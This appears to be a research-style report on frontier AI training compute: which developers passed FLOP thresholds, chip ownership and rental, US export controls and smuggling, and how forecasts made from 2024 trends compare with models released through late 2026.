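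The figure of 3.6×10^25 FLOP for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus is probably too high. Epoch AI imputed it from test scores, a method that overestimated the training compute of two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2.5-72B. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run of that size would cost about $50 million. Denain and Wu estimate that Zhipu spent only $27 million on all its final runs in the twelve months from July 2024, just after it must have trained most of GLM-4-Plus. But Epoch AI also estimates 1.2×10^25 FLOP for an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-4, from its parameter and token counts, so Zhipu may belong on the list anyway.

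Nine developers is therefore a reasonable count, though Aramco and Inflection may also belong. Others may be missing, because Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22 models, including the Chinese video generator Kling, and its search covered only publicly disclosed models.

DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, although DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B were competitive with Llama 3.1 405B. Passing 10^25 FLOP reflects spending, and a developer could build a very good model in 2024 without reaching that threshold. Microsoft and Amazon had far more hardware than most of the eleven, but neither has a model on the list. No university or government laboratory has one either, although the list includes Aramco, an oil company owned mostly by the Saudi state.

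At 10^26 FLOP the field shrinks to two, xAI and probably OpenAI, and neither released its model until February 2025.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, weighted by peak 8-bit speed, but misses some owners. Google alone had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

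Ownership is a poor guide to who trains the largest models, because cloud companies rent much of their hardware to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
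| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own data centres |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then, and perhaps 16 million of those were installed and running, so the five used a little under two fifths of the capacity in operation. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other workloads. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

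OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, or about 6 percent of all the AI chips sold by then. A year later its share was about 9 percent. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent, and their stock keeps growing a third faster than the world's, their combined share will double in two and a half years.

These two companies could compete only because they rented computing capacity. Anthropic uses a campus that Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates the campus's capital cost at $35 billion, more than seven times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. A young company couldn't have paid for that itself or easily borrowed the money.

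This arrangement makes the labs dependent on their suppliers. Google supplies chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic and competes with them through Gemini. Such a supplier could raise prices, favour its own researchers when chips are scarce, or learn about a rival's plans from its orders. There is little public evidence that any supplier has done this, and the labs have reduced the risk by spreading their orders. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on Microsoft's Azure, but it signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic also rents from xAI, another competitor, and agreed to pay it up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second Memphis data centre, about twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

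So there were more developers than landlords in 2024, and the number of developers depended partly on the landlords' willingness to rent.

### Where the chips are

AI compute is divided even more unevenly between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, and the remaining 18 percent in all other countries. The estimate is based on customs records and production data, and includes the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of individual large systems, found about 75 percent of total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China.

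China's own production doesn't come close to filling the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI compute.

Trade statistics provide some of the evidence for smuggling. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. The servers were priced at $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is in the range for AI servers. The mismatch suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade figures can differ for innocent reasons.

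A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it. GPUs that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's total, so the 10 percent figure understates the compute Chinese developers could train with, at least until November 2026.

### Export controls and the H800

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The original rule required a licence only for chips that reached both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on links to other chips. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence because it matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links, which kept it below the second limit.

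In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the limit on links and began using a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak TFLOP/s × bits per number

The US export rule of October 2023 restricts chips mainly by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in teraflops multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 and H800 both score about 15,800, whether calculated from 989 teraflops at 16 bits or 1,979 at 8 bits. The rule's main limit was 4,800, so exporting the H800 to China now required a licence, as exporting the H100 already did. DeepSeek presumably bought the H800s for V3 in the year when they could be sold to China without one. Nvidia's next export chip, the H20, scores about 2,400, which is below the limit.

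The controls affected both the speed of the links in V3's cluster and the number of good chips DeepSeek could get. The number of chips probably mattered more, since the network could have connected eight times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used.

The US government has eased chip export rules at times as well as tightened them. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved licence applications for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but ten months later BIS closed another route.

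A Chinese developer that couldn't buy an H100 could legally rent thousands of them in a third country. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting conditions.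 Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or at most 330 of the GB300s that Reflection used for Beam. At the speed of DeepSeek's own run, 760 H100s could train V3 in a little under five months, but would need more than a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer could rent 760 chips at each of several data centres, but the threshold also applies to data centres that operate together over a network, as they would probably have to for a single training run.

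The rule seems to matter to the companies it targets. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). How BIS will decide on licence applications is still unknown.

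### The case that cost shuts others out

The cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Cottier and colleagues concluded that if this continued, only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for such models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that as AI supercomputers grew, companies' share of their total performance rose and the share of governments and universities fell. If past trends continued, the leading system of 2030 would contain two million chips and cost $200 billion.

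Falling hardware prices used to soften this, but renting GPUs got more expensive in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent during the year and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. In late November, an hour on Nvidia's newer B300 cost $7.19, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. At that price, the BF16 arithmetic an H100 can do in an hour cost about $3.16, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 that was normal in 2024. Long contracts cost less than the index price, so large customers may have paid less, but small developers are the least likely to get long contracts on good terms.

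### The case that it doesn't

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual counterexample to the claim that only the richest companies could afford a frontier training run. Its final run was priced at $5.6 million, and it performed about as well as a Meta model that used more than eleven times as much compute. V3 was also free to download.

Using a model of a given quality has also become much cheaper. In a study that Stewart summarises, Roodman and Emberson found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen about 47 percent a quarter for three years, or about 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. The rate varies widely, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

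The 13-fold fall in the cost of getting answers from a finished model is good evidence that more people can use capable AI, but it is weak evidence about who can train it. A developer with huge resources can lower that cost by training a small model for longer, so prices could keep falling at this rate even if only three companies in the world did the training.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are better evidence of wider access, because users don't need the developer's permission. The best are some months behind the closed models. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. Such attacks had previously required a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. GLM 5.3 failed against Chrome. A lag of some months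 gives little protection against misuse, even if few companies can afford to train frontier models.

### Last year's frontier

Whether cheap imitation opens the frontier itself can be put as a calculation. Suppose that better training methods spread to everyone at once, and that a developer always has 1/k of the leader's compute. Its lag behind the leader is then

lag in years = ln k ÷ ln(g × a)

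where g is the yearly growth in the leader's compute and a is the yearly growth in what a given amount of compute achieves. With g at 4.5, the trend up to 2024, and a at 3.5, in the middle of the usual estimates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 10 months behind. With a hundredth, it is 20 months behind.

Those developers have to increase their compute as fast as the leader does to avoid falling further behind. A developer whose compute stays fixed still benefits from better methods, but it falls another six and a half months behind every year. If the leader's compute only doubled each year, the gap would grow by about four months a year.

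DeepSeek-V3 did better than the formula predicts. The largest runs of 2024 used about 90 times as much compute as V3, so the formula implies that V3 should have lagged by 20 months and been about as good as GPT-4, released in March 2023. It scored about as well on MMLU as GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. MMLU doesn't separate strong models well, but DeepSeek was probably also more efficient than most developers. OpenAI also seems to have gained less than it hoped from the extra compute in GPT-4.5.

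The lag can be shorter still when the leader's advance is a new method rather than a bigger training run. DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. DeepSeek did, however, need its V3 model as a starting point.

Some imitation also depends more directly on the leaders, through distillation, which means training on another model's output. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this with American models and concludes that it could undercut the chip controls. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait until the other model exists, and that model's owner can try to cut off access, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with some success. Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about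 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. The company therefore has other ways to improve, but the delay suggests that it valued distillation as a cheap one.

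On balance, imitation widens access to roughly last year's level, and occasionally to something much newer. Research budgets point the same way. Final runs took between 10 and 23 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If those shares are typical, a company that makes one run of a given size in a year needs a research budget of this order:

| Final run (FLOP) | Rental price at $2 per GPU-hour | Implied R&D compute budget |
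|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | $60–150 million |
| 10^26 | $140 million | $0.6–1.5 billion |
| 3×10^26 | $420 million | $1.9–4.4 billion |

MiniMax and Z.ai, with R&D compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million, could afford the run in the table's top row but not the other two. OpenAI, with about $5 billion in 2024, could afford all three. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on compute that year, including compute for serving customers, so a run the size of Grok-3 would have been hard to afford. Google and Meta could easily have paid for one, so either they chose to use their compute differently or they did a run that outsiders don't know about.

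The gap in budgets has since widened. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, for both research and customers. By Stewart's figures, six leading Chinese developers (ByteDance, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax) were earning a combined $11 billion or so a year from AI in October, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. ByteDance and Alibaba can draw on profits from their other businesses, but the other four would need outside investors to pay for a frontier research programme. Under the November rule, even a company with the money may not be able to rent the chips.

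## How forecasts made from the 2024 figures have fared

In May 2024, Epoch AI estimated from fourteen years of data that the compute used to train leading AI models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Extending that rate from Llama 3.1 405B gives roughly the right training compute for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, but starting from GPT-4 gives a figure three to six times too large.

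### Four- to fivefold a year

Epoch AI measured growth in several groups of models. A "notable" model is one that was highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best on a recognised test.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable models, recent years only | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4-fold | 1.5–11.8 |
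| Top ten by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top ten by compute at release | After 2018 | 4.2-fold | 3.6–4.9 |
| Top ten language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 3.1–7.3 |

The 4.2-fold rate excludes two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI had reasons to treat them as outliers, but excluding them makes a large difference when the rate compounds.

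As a check, Epoch AI projected training compute forward from GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Fourfold annual growth gives 1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4×10^25 for Gemini Ultra, while fivefold growth gives 3×10^25 and 8×10^25. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2×10^25 and 5×10^25, fall within these ranges. However, the data available in 2020 supported a wider range of growth rates, from 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold, which would have put GPT-4 between 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP.

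### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into three parts:

| Part | Growth per year | 80 percent interval | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 2.9-fold |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 2.3-fold |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 2.0-fold |

Multiplying the three yearly growth rates gives 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute, because many models lack figures for at least one of the three. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation may have added perhaps 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models.

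Run length is the one source of compute growth that can't keep increasing. For the trend to continue, a run that took 100 days in 2024 would have to last 234 days in 2026 and almost a year in 2027. By then, the developer would be finishing a model designed a year earlier, when better chips were already available. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, compute grows only 2.4- to 2.8-fold a year.

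Training runs may well have stopped getting longer. *gw's Shortform*, a November 2026 discussion of OpenAI's training, notes that outsiders usually put the largest runs at three to four months. GPT-4.5's 2024 run likely took 90 to 165 days.

### The trend and the record

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP and came out in July 2024, 26 months (2.17 years) before GPT-6 Astra. The trend therefore predicts:

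3.8×10^25 × 4^2.17 ≈ 7.7×10^26 FLOP

3.8×10^25 × 5^2.17 ≈ 1.2×10^27 FLOP

Our World in Data lists Astra at about 9.4×10^26, which implies growth of 4.4-fold a year. The models in between followed no such smooth path:

| Model | Released | Trend from Llama (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 0.8–1.0×10^26 | 4.6×10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.8–1.0×10^26 | 2.6×10^26 |
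| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.4–1.8×10^26 | about 5×10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.6–2.0×10^26 | less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.8–1.2×10^27 | 9.4×10^26 |

Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 were far above the trend line, even if Grok-3 used only 3×10^26 FLOP, the estimate that best fits xAI's statements. The compute of the largest known run then hardly grew for more than a year, and the trend line rose to meet it.

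Starting from Llama also makes the forecast look better, because Llama wasn't the largest model of its day. Epoch AI's compute estimate is higher for Gemini Ultra, which was announced seven months earlier. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, the trend predicts between 2.7×10^27 and 5.9×10^27 FLOP for September 2026. Growth to Astra was about 3.0-fold a year from GPT-4, about 2.9-fold from Gemini Ultra, and only 1.6-fold from Grok-3.

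The compute used in the largest training runs has probably grown about threefold a year since 2023. This rate relies heavily on one outside estimate for Astra, but if that estimate is off by a factor of two, the rate only changes to 2.4 or 3.6. Our World in Data still gives 4.3-fold a year for notable models since 2010, but a recent slowdown barely affects an average over so many years, and many of the newest models have no compute figure.

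### Anthropic's statement

Claude models are among those without published figures, and outside estimates had been too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. The models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post.

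The total includes post-training, which McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Without that confirmation, the statement would be much less informative, since post-training can now take more GPU-hours than pretraining, as it did for Reflection's Beam. It is still unclear whether a small Claude's total includes any share of the training of a larger model that generated text for it.

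McCandlish didn't name the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a hobbyist who estimates training runs and replied in the same thread, infers from the word "most" that the statement leaves room for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable line, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models started from a run of 3×10^26 FLOP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. After the statement, he halved his hardware estimate and cut his guess for active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion.

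The episode should lower confidence in similar estimates for Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's capabilities, cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's total compute supply. *my picture of the present in ai* gives a fuller version of the argument, in which 200,000 H100s running in FP8 at 40 percent utilisation do about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in three months. In BF16 they would do half as much. More importantly, the calculation gives only the size of a run Anthropic could have done, and the same kind of reasoning produced estimates that were too high for GPT-4o and apparently for Opus.

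Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most others because it believes it trains more efficiently. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't know whether it does, since other developers don't share their figures either.

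### Billion-dollar runs

Amodei said in 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. The two largest runs of the year cost about $390 million (GPT-4.5) and $420 million (Grok-3) at rental prices, so his figure was probably too high by about a factor of two. It is still possible, because the range for GPT-4.5 goes up to $1.2 billion. It would also be about right if he was counting some of the experiments. His company spent only tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

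Cottier and colleagues predicted that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year. They put the owner's cost of GPT-4 at $40 million, which at that rate would grow to about $860 million by September 2026 and $1 billion two months later.

GPT-6 Astra allows a rough test of the forecast. Its 9.4×10^26 FLOP would take 660 million H100-hours in BF16 at 40 percent utilisation, or 377 million in FP8 at 35 percent. At $1.17 per hour, the owner's cost for Llama 3.1 405B, the run would cost $440 million to $770 million. On that basis, the forecast looks somewhat high but could still come true on time. At a rental price of $2 per hour, the run would cost $750 million to $1.3 billion, so the first billion-dollar run may already have happened. These estimates are approximate because OpenAI presumably used newer chips than the H100.

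### The number of models above 10^26 FLOP

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP:

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest run from spending, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then assumed that the sizes of other models relative to the largest would be distributed much as in the past, and multiplied that distribution by the expected number of new models. In the median scenario, the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year and use a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Epoch AI lowered its spending assumptions after finding that the first version of the projection would need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

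The forecast covers only publicly known models that would qualify as notable. It counts training runs, so models that share a base, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, count as one.

With four weeks to go, the forecast can't be scored exactly because so many compute figures are missing. But 30 looks too high, since five developers (OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic) probably account for most runs of this size and would need to have done six each since early 2025. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are no longer on the list, and DeepSeek's largest documented model is below even 10^25 by the six-operation rule. The total seems more likely to be closer to the conservative scenario's 10.

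If so, the conservative scenario will have come close for the wrong reason. Epoch AI assumed that AI progress would disappoint and investment would level off. But Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's grew threefold a year. Developers spent less of this money than expected on individual final training runs.

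### Where the compute went

The first change in how developers allocated compute came from reasoning training. According to Epoch AI, developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to improve performance with more post-training, which used so little compute that they could multiply it without adding much to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. For example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would match what previously took $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by test.

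This explains how GPT-5 could be better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get something better still. According to Epoch AI, that would have required many experiments, which are slow and expensive on a large model, and training tasks that OpenAI would have had to design. OpenAI had little time because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding.

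Those experiments compete with final runs for the same chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. By those figures, the budget nearly doubled while the flagship model's final run shrank.

Construction time was another limit, since a new data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, though xAI finished Colossus in four. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a developer ordering a site today has to plan for a run 8 to 25 times as large as its current one, before knowing whether the current one was worth it. Microsoft's Arizona campus, a likely OpenAI site, reached 205,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, about the minimum for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Astra came out a year after the campus reached that size.

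### The case for a pause

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute matches it in eight months, and from then on, tripling post-training at least doubles the whole budget, so developers would soon have to pay for larger runs again. The prediction was right, as Astra's compute estimate is 3.6 times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had warned that shortages of good text or training tasks could hinder this growth, but neither prevented it.

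OpenAI has since published data that fit this account, giving the prediction error of 13 of its models before post-training on internal code they had not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error fell by 0.022 a year (on a logarithmic scale) from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same data as showing little change in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

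gw offers the plainest explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its stock of chips and its list of untried improvements both grew. In early 2026 it got pretraining working again and used both at once, in a few progressively larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know this, and presents it as the explanation that others have to beat.

The data alone can't show whether the lower error came from more compute or from better methods. There is also some doubt about the measurement, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden bend might be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

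If this is a recovery, it comes partly from one-time gains, such as OpenAI's use of spare chips, that can't be repeated. Developers may also choose to go slower. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. At threefold growth a year, a six-week delay makes a difference of about 14 percent, which is too small to show up in estimates like these. A longer pause would show up, and none of the forecasts above allowed for one. Nesov now expects Anthropic's postponed run to take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

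### What size says about capability

Even if the largest training runs are growing again, their size may predict capability less well than it did in 2024. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index, a combination of many tests, has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The faster rise began just as growth in the largest runs stalled.

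*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same prediction error after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than either and scored 137, according to a summary of Anthropic's data by the Japanese news site oaoage. GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run therefore added about 10 points over GPT-4o, while reasoning training on a smaller model added 22.

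Better pretraining methods weaken the link too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and public text. From 2019 to 2025, better text made pretraining 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the usual estimates of three- to fourfold a year, perhaps because the models were tiny (trained with at most 10^19 FLOP), the tests were easy and the best methods are secret.

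Some researchers would therefore replace FLOP as the yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on prediction error, which reflects better methods as well as more compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in response but objected that the measure misses everything models learn from reinforcement learning. FLOP counts at least include that stage, though they can't show how well the developer used it.

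backslashN considers Anthropic's statement bad news for international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large clusters, because training a dangerous model might take less compute than the monitors look for. Nesov replies that better methods reduce the compute needed but don't eliminate it. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. That is about 70 million H100-hours in BF16 at 40 percent utilisation, or 33,000 H100s for three months.
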